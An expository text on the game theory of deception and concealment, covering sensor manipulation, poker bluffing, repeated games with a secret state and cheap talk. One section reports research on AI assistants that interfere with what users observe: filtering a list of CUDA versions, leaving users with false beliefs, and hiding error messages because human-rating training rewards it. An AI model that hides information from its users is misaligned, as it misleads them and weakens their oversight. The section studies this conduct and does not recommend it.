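Now the attacker gets a sensor that reports, for each target separately, whether it has detected any units there. It detects each hidden unit with probability q. The defender can also leave a unit uncamouflaged, and the sensor detects a shown unit with probability p, which is at least q. Showing more than one unit never helps the defender. If a target has n units and the defender shows s of them, the chance of a detection there is

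χ(n, s) = 1 − (1 − p)ˢ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˢ

When p = q = 0.3, showing a unit makes no difference. The sensor detects something at the stronger target with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 and at the weaker one with probability 0.3. The attacker's best plan is to avoid a target if it is the only one with a detection, and otherwise to toss a coin. The probability of a detection at the stronger target alone is 0.51 × 0.7 = 0.357, and at the weaker target alone it is 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.147. The attacker tosses a coin in the remaining 0.496 of cases, and so hits the weaker target with probability 0.357 + 0.496/2 = 0.605. The expected loss is 0.605 × 0.4 + 0.395 × 0.8 = 0.558.

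The general solution in Hespanha and colleagues gives the same number. When the sensor is good enough and the defender does best by splitting the units, the value is (c₁ + c₂ − e₁)/2, where e₁ = (c₂ − c₁)(χ(2, 0) − χ(1, 1)). Here e₁ = 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.084, so the value is (1.2 − 0.084)/2 = 0.558. Putting all three units together would be worse for the defender, because the sensor would detect them 66% of the time and the attacker's expected cost would be only 0.17.

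Next let p = 0.9, with q still 0.3. The defender can now make the weaker target look strong by showing its lone unit. If the defender does so in 35% of games, the chance of a detection at the weaker target is 0.65 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.51, the same as at the stronger one. Since the sensor's readings at the two targets are independent, every combination of readings leaves the attacker's belief at one half. The sensor is worthless and the cost returns to 0.6. The 35% comes from the same solution, in which the defender hides the lone unit with probability

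(χ(1, 1) − χ(2, 0)) / (χ(1, 1) − χ(1, 0)) = (0.9 − 0.51)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.65

The defender has to keep to this proportion. If the defender always hid the lone unit, the attacker could avoid detections and get 0.558. If the defender always showed it, a lone detection would usually mark the weaker target, and an attacker who went towards detections would do even better, at 0.522. An attacker who kept avoiding detections against that defender would get 0.678, which is worse than having no sensor. A sensor can therefore hurt an attacker who trusts the manual, though not one who takes the defender's strategy into account when reading it.

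### The threshold, and why full control gains nothing

Hespanha and colleagues call a sensor reliable if it is at least as likely to detect something at the stronger target, when both units there are hidden, as at the weaker target, when its one unit is shown. If the sensor detects a hidden unit with probability q and a shown unit with probability p, it detects at least one of two hidden units with probability 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q², so it is reliable when 2q − q² ≥ p. If the sensor is unreliable, the defender can choose how often to show the lone unit so that the two targets look alike. If 2q − q² > p, the weaker target produces fewer detections even when the defender always shows its unit, so the attacker keeps some advantage.

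| q (hidden unit) | p (shown unit) | 2q − q² | Attacker's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | No sensor | – | 0.600 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.558 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.578 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.600 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.598 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

If the sensor detects shown units 90% of the time (p = 0.9), it is worthless to the attacker unless it detects hidden ones (q) more than 68% of the time. Improving q from 0.3 to 0.6 would therefore gain the attacker nothing. q is too low for the sensor to be useful in two thirds of all pairs of values with p at least as large as q, although this fraction doesn't measure how common such sensors are in practice.

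Raising p from 0.3 to 0.9 makes the sensor detect more, but it hurts the attacker because it also gives the defender a way to alter the readings. The theorem that information can't hurt its holder in a zero-sum game doesn't cover a change that gives the opponent a new option. It compares only sources of information about a state that nobody chooses. The theorem does explain why the attacker's loss never rises above 0.6, since the attacker can always ignore the sensor.

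The last row of the table covers full control, where the sensor detects a unit if and only if the defender shows it. The attacker can keep the cost at or below 0.6 by ignoring the sensor and tossing a coin, and the defender can keep it at or above 0.6 by hiding every unit and choosing the stronger target at random. The value is therefore 0.6, the same as with no sensor. In another equilibrium, the defender always shows one unit, at the stronger target half the time and at the weaker one otherwise. The attacker then sees an actual unit in every game but learns nothing about which target to attack. Manipulating the sensor gains the defender only what the sensor would otherwise have been worth to the attacker, which was 0.042 when p = q = 0.3.

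In equilibrium the attacker is uncertain rather than mistaken, so by the narrow definition the defender is concealing information, not deceiving. Hespanha and colleagues nevertheless call it "deception" when the defender shows a unit at the weaker target. In the later chapter *Application and Value of Deception*, Hespanha argues that deception doesn't depend on human weaknesses, because it occurs between perfectly rational players. Those weaknesses can make it far more effective, though. Before the D-Day landings in 1944, the Allies used diversions to persuade the German command that the main assault would come at the Pas de Calais, and Hitler delayed sending several divisions to Normandy as a result. The attacker in the game would never be so wrong on average, because the game assumes that both sides are rational and know the defender's options, costs and sensor.

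The displays can also weaken the defence. To make the weaker target look strong, the defender must have a unit there, and a two-one split is a poor defence if two units offer little protection. With c₁ = 0.2, c₂ = 0.6 and no sensor, the defender prefers to keep all three units together, and the attacker's cost is 0.5. A sensor with q = 0.3 and p = 0.9 reduces this to 0.42, even though it fails the reliability condition. Hespanha concludes that the defender limits its use of deception in such cases. The limit is loose in this example, where the defender still shows a lone unit in 81% of games, because three units kept together are easy to detect.

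### Paying to corrupt a signal

Fuchs and Khargonekar's *Games, Deception, and Jones' Lemma* extends the analysis to any finite zero-sum game in which one player can corrupt the other's sensors but incurs a penalty for doing so. Corruption can't push the observer below the value of the game with no sensors, for the same reason as before. How close it brings the observer to that value depends on the penalty and the number of sensors.

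In their main example, a drug dealer hides drugs in a warehouse or a community centre, and the police choose which one to raid. The police get 5 for a successful raid on the warehouse and 4 for one on the centre. A failed raid gets them 3 at the warehouse but only 1 at the centre, where it causes a public outcry. With no informants, the value of the game to the police is 3.4. If the police always knew where the drugs were, the dealer would always use the centre and the police would get 4.

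Suppose five informants are never mistaken, but the dealer can bribe each of them for 0.2, which counts as a gain for the police. In equilibrium, the dealer uses the centre 80% of the time and bribes nobody. The other 20% of the time, the dealer uses the warehouse and bribes all five to name the centre, so the police hear the same report every time. This is pooling, in which behaviour is the same in different hidden states and so reveals nothing about them.

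The police get 3.6 instead of 3.4, even though the reports carry no information. The extra 0.2 is the dealer's average spending on bribes, which total 1 in one case out of five. The dealer has to pay to keep the reports uninformative, because the police would be more likely to raid the warehouse if any informant named it. When bribing every informant costs more than 3 in total, the dealer always uses the centre and the police get the full 4. At 0.2 per bribe, this happens with more than 15 informants.

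Fuchs and Khargonekar connect this result with Jones' Lemma, a maxim named after the British intelligence scientist R. V. Jones. It holds that deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information, but that a deceiver who controls more of those channels is more likely to be believed. Limiting the number of signals an opponent can corrupt may protect an observer in a similar way to a high price.

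### An assistant that hides things from its user

So far the agent altering the observations has wanted the observer to do badly. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent with the same goal as the observer may also hide information, though there is a sense in which it never has reason to, since information can't hurt players who share a payoff.

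In an assistance game, a human user and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the user knows the preferences it depends on. In the partially observable version, each can also see things the other can't. An optimal pair of policies, one for each player, gives the highest expected reward of any pair.

An action by the assistant interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the user a strictly more informative observation in Blackwell's sense. Requiring the same effect on the world excludes cases where the assistant withholds information only because providing it would hinder the task.

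Often an optimal assistant reveals as much as it can. In one example, it tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors, on a remote machine, and succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't, or do nothing and get 0. If the assistant leaves logging off, the user does nothing. If it turns logging on, the user sees any error message and runs the experiment only when it will work, for an average of 0.5. By contrast, training on human ratings can reward a system for hiding such error messages. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant knows nothing the user doesn't, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interfering actions.

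The result changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose the user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the other software on the machine, but it can only remove entries from the list, not send a message. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a user with the full list picks the right one a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible ones, the user succeeds every time. In this game every optimal pair of policies includes interfering actions.

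### How this fits with the value of information

The contradiction disappears when we compare whole policies. A user who knows only that the assistant has removed some entries has less information than one with the full list. But a user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the short list which versions will work. The short list is not a garbling of the full one, because nobody could produce it by adding noise to the full list without knowing which versions are compatible. The user has lost some information about which versions are available but gained more useful information about which are compatible.

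Emmons and colleagues call an assistant's policy interfering if another policy with the same effects would be more informative to a user who knew which policy the assistant was following. They prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere. At each step, the proof selects, from the optimal policies, one that leaves the least entropy in the user's belief about the state. If a more informative policy with the same effects existed, the user could add noise to the observations it produced and act exactly as before. That policy would then also be optimal and leave less entropy, which contradicts the selection. Adding noise in this way uses Blackwell's argument that an agent can always ignore information, applied here to two players with one goal.

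Under the same definition, inaction can count as interference. An assistant that knows a door is locked could show the user this by visibly trying the handle, which would change nothing else. If it leaves the handle alone, it is withholding that information.

A user who knows the assistant's policy, or has a correct prior over the policies it might follow, can form calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes. Emmons and colleagues therefore call the assistant's behavior interference rather than deception. However, their example also works for a user who takes the list at face value and so falsely believes that the missing versions are unavailable. This belief does no harm while the only task is to pick a version, but it could matter later if the user wanted to change the other software to suit a newer version. The assistant's filtering also meets the test for strategic concealment,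 because it depends on what the user will do with the list.

An assistant with an unlimited channel to the user doesn't need interfering actions, since it can say which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this is enough in practice, because messages take time to read and users may not understand them.

Sharing all private information would also make good policies easier to compute, because it turns the game into an ordinary single-agent POMDP. Finding an optimal pair of policies for the original game is far harder in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a repeated version, which guarantee that the players' average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. In that model, the user sees the hidden state and acts before the assistant does, so the assistant cannot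 interfere with what the user sees.

### Interfering to learn, and to simplify

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the user wants. In another example, a user picks one of two computers, and the assistant must later choose a computer for the user. The user cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors and only a little about the brand of an ordinary processor. If both machines on offer have ordinary processors, the assistant learns only about the weaker preference. It can make one of them look like a graphics machine and see which the user picks. The loss from a wrong choice is 1 now and 10 later.

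This interference is present in the policy as a whole and not only in single actions. It would be unnecessary if the user and the assistant agreed that picking the first machine means "graphics", because the user could then signal the stronger preference. Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible and show that the assistant must interfere if the user just picks the better machine each time. Two-way communication again removes the need to interfere. Asking would be simpler in this example, but the researchers have in mind an assistant that makes many decisions, where constant questions would be a burden.

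A third reason arises when the user makes mistakes. Under Boltzmann rationality, a common model of imperfect choice, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected value). The user chooses almost perfectly when β is large and at random when β = 0. Suppose a user must pick one of two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary identifies the right setting, and a full manual also gives its value.

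With the summary, the user compares an expected value of 4 with 0. When β = 1, they choose correctly 98.2% of the time and get 3.93 on average. With the manual, they choose correctly 99.9% of the time when the right setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average of 3.86. The assistant should therefore provide the summary, even though neither player has any private information.

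Here information has negative value even though there is no opponent and no conflict of interest. Blackwell's argument requires an agent that can ignore information it doesn't need, but this user can't ignore the size of the stakes. The result depends on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues leave other models of human error and tests with human subjects to future work.

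### What the product experiment found

To see how these incentives combine, Emmons and colleagues simulated a user choosing among five products, with 30,000 trials for each setting. A product's worth is the sum of two attributes, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The user sees only the first attribute, and the assistant sees the second for some of the products. The assistant can hide products but can't send messages. The user then chooses among the remaining products with Boltzmann probabilities based on their first attributes. For any fixed number of hidden products, the assistant does best by hiding those with the lowest second attributes, counting an attribute it can't see as 0.5.

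When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products and leaving one, which meant making the choice itself, although it saw the second attribute of only two products. A purely random user would get 1.00 on average from the full list and 1.21 from the one product left. As the user became more rational, hiding too many products led to worse results, because it also removed products that the user could see were good.

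The amount of private information mattered in the way the theory predicts. An assistant that saw nothing privately lowered the reward with each product it hid, while one that saw more did better by hiding more, up to a point. For a user who always picks the highest visible attribute, the averages follow from the known averages of ranked random numbers:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no second attributes | Assistant sees all five |
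|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

With full private information, hiding two or three products is best. Hiding four is no better than hiding none, because the choice then depends only on the second attribute instead of only on the first. If the two agents could share everything they saw, they would average 1.48. Hiding products therefore recovers a little over half of what they lose by not having a channel.

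The simulated user never infers anything from a product's absence, and the assistant must hide the same number of products every time, regardless of their quality. An assistant free to vary the number could do at least as well.

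## Acting on private information without giving it away

The assistant in the product experiment decided what its user would see. A poker player can hide a card but not the bets, which everyone at the table sees. A player who bets the same way with every card reveals nothing about the card, but also gains nothing from knowing it. If the bets depend on the card, an opponent who knows the player's habits can use Bayes' rule to infer from a bet which cards are likely.

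A player who acts on private information risks revealing it to the opponent. The best way to handle this risk depends on what the opponent could do with the information and how long the secret stays useful.

### Bluffing in three-card poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn cut poker down to three cards so that he could work out every optimal strategy. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and draws a card from a pack containing a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can pass or bet one more chip. If the first player passes, the second has the same choice. Once either player bets, the other either calls by adding a chip or folds and gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card takes the pot.

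Several decisions are easy. Nobody should call with a jack or fold a king. Betting a queen is pointless, because a jack will fold and a king will call. The remaining questions are how often to bluff by betting a jack, how often to call with a queen, and whether the first player should bet a king at once or pass in the hope that the opponent will bet. Kuhn's solution gives these probabilities, where α can be any number from 0 to 1/3:

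| Decision | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a jack | α | 1/3 |
| Bet a king | 3α | 1 |
| Call a bet with a queen | 1/3 + α | 1/3 |

Suppose you hold the queen and your opponent bets. The opponent was equally likely to draw the jack or the king, and either player bets a king three times as often as a jack, so the chance of a bluff is 1/4. If you fold, you lose the chip you put in at the start. If you call, you win 2 chips against a jack and lose 2 against a king. If the probability of a bluff is r, calling earns 2r − 2(1 − r) = 4r − 2 chips on average, which equals −1 when r = 1/4. Calling and folding are then equally good, so knowing the bluffing rate doesn't help you.

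The calling rate likewise makes bluffing and passing equally good for a first player with a jack. Passing always loses 1 chip. Betting loses 2 against a king. Against a queen, it wins 1 chip two times in three and loses 2 the rest of the time, for an average of 0. The two cards are equally likely, so betting also loses 1 chip on average.

When both players play optimally, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which Kuhn attributes to having to move first. The second player needs to bluff to keep this advantage. If the second player never bluffed but otherwise played as before, the first player could fold every queen to a bet, bet every king, and win an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand instead.

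The first player has more freedom. With α = 0, the first player always passes on the opening move, which is pooling and reveals nothing. With α = 1/3, the first player bets every king and a third of the jacks, and an observer without a card would learn an average of 0.68 bits about the first player's card from the opening move. The first player loses 1/18 on average in both cases.

How often a player should bluff depends on the size of the bet relative to the initial stake. If the stake is a and the bet is b, the second player should bluff with a jack with probability b/(2a + b), as long as the bet is less than twice the stake. This is 1/5 for a bet of half the stake and 3/7 for a bet of one and a half times the stake. The caller risks more relative to the pot when the bet is larger, so a queen is worth calling with only if the opponent bluffs more often. Kuhn also found that the first player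 no longer has a choice of optimal strategies when the two amounts differ. The first player must bet every king and bluff at the same rate as the second player if the bet is smaller than the stake, and must always pass at first if it is larger.

### A player who bets weak cards by accident

Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, trace uncertainty in poker to the shuffled deck and to an opponent's unknown strategy. A strategy can be unknown even when the opponent isn't trying to conceal anything. For example, the second player might never mean to bluff, but accidentally bet a jack after a pass at a fixed rate, and otherwise play optimally.

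If the second player accidentally bets with 10% of jacks, a bet comes from a jack only 9% of the time. The first player can then fold every queen to a bet, bet every king, and win 0.022 chips per hand instead of losing 0.056. If the accident rate is 60%, a bet comes from a jack 37.5% of the time. The first player should then call with every queen, pass with every king to give the second player a chance to bet, and win 0.033 chips per hand.

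If the second player bets exactly a third of jacks by accident, those bets protect that player as well as deliberate bluffs would, and a record of hands would look the same. But if the first player began to fold every queen, a deliberate bluffer would respond. By betting every jack after a pass, the bluffer could make the first player lose 5/18 per hand, five times the equilibrium loss. The accident-prone player would still bet only a third of jacks, so by the test given earlier that player's cards are statistically hidden.

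In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against seven fixed players of this general kind. When nobody has bet yet, one of them always bets with a jack and never with a queen or king, so its bets reveal its card. The agent won 0.38 big blinds per hand against these players (the big blind is poker's standard betting unit), but only 0.09 when it could not see earlier hands. An equilibrium strategy does not need to see earlier hands, but it gives up most of the winnings available from a fixed opponent's mistakes.

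### When the secret stays the same

In Kuhn's game, the players draw new cards for every hand, so a card that becomes known can't hurt its holder in later hands. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began studying games in which the secret never changes. Renault describes their model and results in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*.

Chance selects state a with probability p and state b otherwise. The informed player learns the state, while the observer knows only p. In every round, the informed player picks a row of a payoff table and the observer picks a column at the same time. The observer then owes the informed player the amount at that row and column in the true state's table. Both players see the moves, but the observer doesn't see the payments because, as Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) point out in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*,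 they would soon give the state away. Each player cares about the average payment over a very long game.

Renault's three examples have the payoffs below, with p = 1/2. The payoffs go from the left column to the right.

| Game | Row | Payoffs in state a | Payoffs in state b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game | Top | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| | Bottom | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Prize game | Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| | Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
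| Three-column game | Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| | Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

In the penalty game, the informed player should use the secret fully. Playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b earns 0 in every round, the highest possible payoff. The observer learns the state from the first move but can't benefit from knowing it.

The same plan works only briefly in the prize game. It earns 1/2 on average in the first round, whatever the observer does, but after that the observer knows the state and picks the column that pays nothing. If the informed player instead ignores the secret and tosses a coin to choose a row in every round, the observer learns nothing and the player earns 1/4 per round on average. Over a long game, this is the best policy. If the game has a known last round, the informed player can toss coins until then and use the secret at the end, when the observer has no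 time left to respond. Over T rounds this earns an average of 1/4 + 1/(4T) per round, so the secret adds less per round as the game gets longer.

In the three-column game, the informed player gains nothing on average by either hiding the state or revealing it. If the informed player's row is unrelated to the state, the observer can always choose Right, which loses 2 as often as it gains 2. If the row reveals the state, the observer chooses Middle in state a and Left in state b, and the informed player gets 0.

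The informed player does better by revealing part of the secret. In state a, the player picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4. In state b, these probabilities are reversed. The player then repeats the chosen row for the rest of the game. An observer who knows this plan and sees Top assigns probability 3/4 to state a. If the observer plays Left, the average loss is 3. Middle loses 1 on average, because it loses 4 in state b, which has probability 1/4. Right also loses 1 on average, because it loses 2 with probability 3/4 and gains 2 with probability 1/4. The observer therefore loses at least 1 per round on average, and the same holds after Bottom by symmetry.

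The player draws the row once and repeats it in every round, so only the first move gives the observer information. That move is like a reading from a sensor that is right 75% of the time. If the player instead drew a new row each round with the same probabilities, the majority of the first 11 rows would identify the state about 97% of the time.

### How much to reveal

The observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After the first move, the observer's belief is either 3/4 or 1/4, and in both cases its entropy is 0.81 bits. The informed player has therefore leaked 0.19 bits, and reveals nothing more however long the game lasts. The table shows the results when the player makes the first move more or less revealing and then plays as well as possible without revealing anything further.

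| Belief in state a after Top | Leak in bits | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The payoffs come from the non-revealing value, u(p). This is the value of the game when the observer assigns probability p to state a and the informed player acts as though they don't know the state either. It equals the value of the game whose payoff table is the average of the two states' tables, weighted by p and 1 − p. For the three-column game, u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and |4p − 2|. It has two peaks of height 1, at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, and falls to 0 at p = 0, 1/2 and 1.

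The informed player can choose which beliefs the observer ends up with, within one limit. The observer's possible beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the prior, as with the jailer's answers to the prisoner. The splitting lemma says that this is the only limit. Suppose the player wants belief pₛ to arise with probability λₛ, and these beliefs average to the prior p. The player then sends signal s in state k with probability

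xₖ(s) = λₛ pₛ(k) / p(k)

where p(k) and pₛ(k) are the probabilities of state k under each belief. The signal can simply be a choice of row. To reach beliefs of 3/4 and 1/4 equally often from a prior of 1/2, the player should choose Top in state a with probability (½ × ¾)/½ = ¾, as in the example. The same lemma is central to the theory of persuasion by a sender who commits to a rule for its messages.

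By splitting the prior and then revealing nothing more, the informed player earns the weighted average of u at the new beliefs. The best such average is the concavification of u at p, written cav u(p):

cav u(p) = max Σ λₛ u(pₛ)

The maximum runs over all ways of splitting p. The graph of cav u looks like a string stretched tightly over the graph of u. Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the long game is cav u(p).

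In the prize game, u(p) = p(1 − p). This function is concave, so cav u = u and the player gains nothing by splitting. In the penalty game, u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is negative except at p = 0 and p = 1. Here cav u is 0 everywhere, and the player achieves 0 by splitting the prior into certainty of a and certainty of b. In the three-column game, cav u is flat between the two peaks of u, so cav u(½) = 1.

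Computing cav u(p) is easy with two states but harder with many. Gilpin and Sandholm give an algorithm that approximates it as closely as desired. When the number of states is fixed, the algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the required accuracy.

### Why the informed player can't do better

The splitting lemma shows that the informed player can earn at least cav u(p). The other half of the proof shows that cleverer plans, such as leaking the secret slowly over thousands of rounds, don't earn more. It does this by measuring how much the player's actions depend on the secret and how much the observer's belief moves.

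We can measure how much the player uses the secret in a round by taking the probability with which the player chooses each row in the true state, subtracting the average of that probability over the states, weighted by the observer's current belief, and adding up the absolute differences. Renault proves that the expected total equals the expected movement of the observer's belief in that round, measured by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the states. In the first round of the three-column game, for example, the player in state a chooses Top with probability ¾ and Bottom with probability ¼, while the average is ½ each, so the total difference is ¼ + ¼ = ½. The belief moves from (½, ½) to (¾, ¼) or (¼, ¾), also a total of ½.

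Suppose the observer plays optimally in each round for the current belief. An informed player who ignored the secret in that round would earn at most u at that belief. Using the secret can add at most M times the movement of the belief, where M is the largest absolute value of any payoff in the tables.

The belief can't keep moving forever. On average, tomorrow's belief equals today's, so movements in different rounds are uncorrelated and their expected squares add up. The sum for state a can't exceed p(1 − p), which is 1/4 for a prior of 1/2, however long the game is. Most rounds of a long game must therefore leave the belief almost where it was. Putting these steps together, Renault shows that the value of a game of T rounds lies between cav u(p) and

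cav u(p) + M Σ √(p(k)(1 − p(k))) / √T

where the sum runs over the states. In the prize game, the extra term is 1/√T, so the informed player can gain at most 0.1 per round over 100 rounds by exploiting the game's limited length, and at most 0.01 over 10,000.

### Hiding which map an agent uses

The attacker in Guan and colleagues' grid game also splits the defender's belief, although the game is played only once. The attacker's map is equally likely to be coarse near the goal or coarse near the start, where there are obstacles. Only an attacker with a detailed map of the starting area can reliably steer between the obstacles, so doing this reveals which map it has. The defender then puts up the barrier that harms this attacker most.

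In the solution, an attacker with this map steers between the obstacles 64.2% of the time. The other 35.8% of the time, it takes the path that an attacker with the other map always takes. When the defender sees that shared path, it believes the attacker has this map with probability 0.358/(0.358 + 1) = 0.264, which makes both barriers equally good for the defender. The attacker's average payoff, including the penalty for its steps, is −0.841, compared with −0.978 when the defender knows the map.

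If the prior probability of the detailed starting map is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the attacker with that map copies the shared path only 9% of the time, which again brings the defender's belief to about 0.26. If the prior is 0.2, the belief is already below that level. Raising it would require the attacker with the coarse starting map to vary its path too, and it might then get stuck among the obstacles. Both attackers therefore always take the shared path, and the defender learns nothing.

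These results assume that the attacker commits to its probabilities first and the defender knows them. In Guan and colleagues' solution, the defender chooses each barrier half the time after seeing the shared path. Against that defender, the attacker with the detailed starting map would get −0.35 for the rest of the game by taking the shared path and −0.67 by steering between the obstacles, so it would prefer the shared path every time. If the attacker couldn't commit, the defender would have to choose the barrier aimed at this attacker about 85% of the time to make the two paths equally good, but the attacker's average payoff would still be −0.841.

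### Secrets on both sides

So far only one player has had a secret. Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika (2026), in *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game*, give one to each. A traveller crosses a road network to a secret destination as cheaply as possible. An adversary watches and makes some roads more expensive, and the traveller doesn't know exactly which changes the adversary can make. The expected costs in their example are:

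| Who has a secret | Traveller's expected cost |
|---|---|
| Neither player | 18.76 |
| Only the adversary | 20.30 |
| Only the traveller | 14.70 |
| Both players | 18.41 |

The traveller saves 4.06 by keeping the destination secret when the adversary has no secret, but only 1.89 when the adversary has one, because the traveller must then also choose routes that are safe against either kind of adversary. The adversary's secret adds 1.54 to the cost when the adversary knows the destination, and 3.71 when the destination is secret. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that if one player's secret is worth more, as a percentage of the cost, when the other player also has a secret, then the other player's secret must be worth less. This follows from arithmetic, since adding the two secrets in either order must give the same final cost, and it doesn't predict which player will benefit.

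In a version where only the adversary has a secret, 80% of adversaries are of one type and 20% of another. The rarer type could do more damage at an early junction, but it makes the same change there as the common type, so the traveller's belief stays at 80% to 20% for the first part of the journey. The adversary gains by leaving this belief uneven because it wants to make the journey expensive, not to confuse the traveller. Some earlier work instead treated an even belief as ideal for a deceiver because it has the highest entropy.

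When both players have secrets, Aumann and Maschler's infinitely repeated games may have no value. Renault describes an example by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in which one player can guarantee a payoff of no more than −1/4 per round, while the other can't guarantee to keep that payoff below 0. Where the payoff falls between these two numbers depends on which player knows the other's strategy and can reply to it. Games with a fixed number of rounds do have a value, which approaches a limit as the number of rounds grows.

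### What the opponent has to know

In all these games, as in the warehouse, the observer needs to know the other player's strategy to form the right belief. The informed player's guarantee holds even if the observer doesn't know it. The partly revealing plan earns at least 1 per round against any observer, because after either row the observer loses at least 1 on average, whichever column they choose.

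However, the informed player can earn more than cav u(p) from an observer who is wrong about the informed player's strategy. Suppose the observer thinks the choice of row doesn't depend on the state and always chooses Right. An informed player who plays Top in state a and Bottom in state b then earns 2 in every round. Suppose instead that the observer takes Top as proof of state a and Bottom as proof of state b. The informed player can then play Bottom in state a and Top in state b, and earn 4 in every round after the first, once the observer has seen a row and inferred the wrong state. This second case is deception in the narrow sense, because the observer is certain of the wrong state. The observer never sees the payments, so nothing in the game corrects the mistake.

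An observer can prevent this without knowing the strategy or forming any belief about the state. The method comes from David Blackwell's work in the 1950s on games with several payoffs at once. The observer tracks the average amount the informed player would have earned so far in state a, and does the same for state b. In the three-column game, the observer tries to keep both averages at or below 1. If only the average for state a is above 1, the observer plays Middle, which gives the informed player nothing in that state. If only the average for state b is above 1, the observer plays Left. If both are above 1, the observer plays as though the probability of each state were proportional to the amount by which its average exceeds 1.

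Blackwell's theorem guarantees that the excess shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √T, whatever the informed player does. In the long run, the observer therefore loses little more than 1 per round on average, whichever state is true. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975 that this kind of strategy is optimal for the observer in every Aumann–Maschler game with one informed player.

This defence needs a payoff for each round that the observer can add to a running average. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* considers payoffs that depend on the whole infinite game but stay the same when any finite number of moves change. For example, a research company's success might depend on whether its long-run rate of breakthroughs exceeds some threshold. The most the informed player can guarantee is still cav u(p), which the player can achieve by revealing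 information only once, at the start.

The observer is in a weaker position. An observer who knows the informed player's strategy can hold that player to about cav u(p) by tracking the belief the strategy produces, playing well for that belief, and starting again whenever the belief has moved far enough. The belief eventually settles, so the observer restarts only finitely many times and the early rounds don't affect the payoff. But this reply depends on the informed player's strategy, and in some games of this kind no single plan protects the observer equally well against every strategy.

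## Messages from a sender with its own aims

In the repeated games, every move earned a payoff and also revealed information. A message affects payoffs only through what the receiver does next, so a sender who knows the state can choose a message purely for its effect on the receiver. How much the receiver can learn depends on how closely the two players' aims agree.

Noise and bias both make messages unreliable, but repetition helps only against noise. Suppose a truthful sender answers yes or no over a line that flips one message in ten. If the sender repeats the answer three times and you go with the majority, your chance of a mistake falls from 10% to 2.8%. With five repetitions it falls to 0.9%, because the flips are independent and rarely affect most of the copies. Now suppose the line is perfect but the sender wants you to believe the answer is yes. All five repetitions then come from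 the same decision about what to say, so the last four add no information.

### Cheap talk between players who nearly agree

*Signaling Games* (2007) defines a signalling game as one in which an informed player chooses a signal based on what they know, and an uninformed player chooses an action based on the signal. The signal is cheap talk if sending it does not itself reduce the sender's payoff, whatever its content, and the receiver cannot check it.

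Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cheap talk between players whose aims partly agree. The most studied version of their model fits a department that asks a finance office for money. The department knows how much a project needs, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The office hears the request and grants an amount a. It wants to grant exactly what the project needs and loses (a − θ)². The department always wants b more than the project needs and loses (a − θ − b)². Both players know b, the sender's bias.

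Suppose a department wants 0.05 more than it needs, so b = 1/20. If the office believed every figure, a department that needed 0.40 would ask for 0.45. If the office subtracted 0.05 from every request, the department would ask for 0.50. Exact figures therefore can't be reliable in equilibrium, but vague messages can be. They allow only large exaggerations, and a department that wants slightly more money won't claim to need far more, since it would get more than it wants.

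Suppose the department says only which of several intervals θ lies in. The office's best reply is to grant the midpoint of that interval. A department right on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, so the amount it wants must lie halfway between the two midpoints. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) derives from this condition that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 1/20, each is 0.2 longer, and three such intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 if they have these boundaries:

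| Message | What the project needs | What the office grants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

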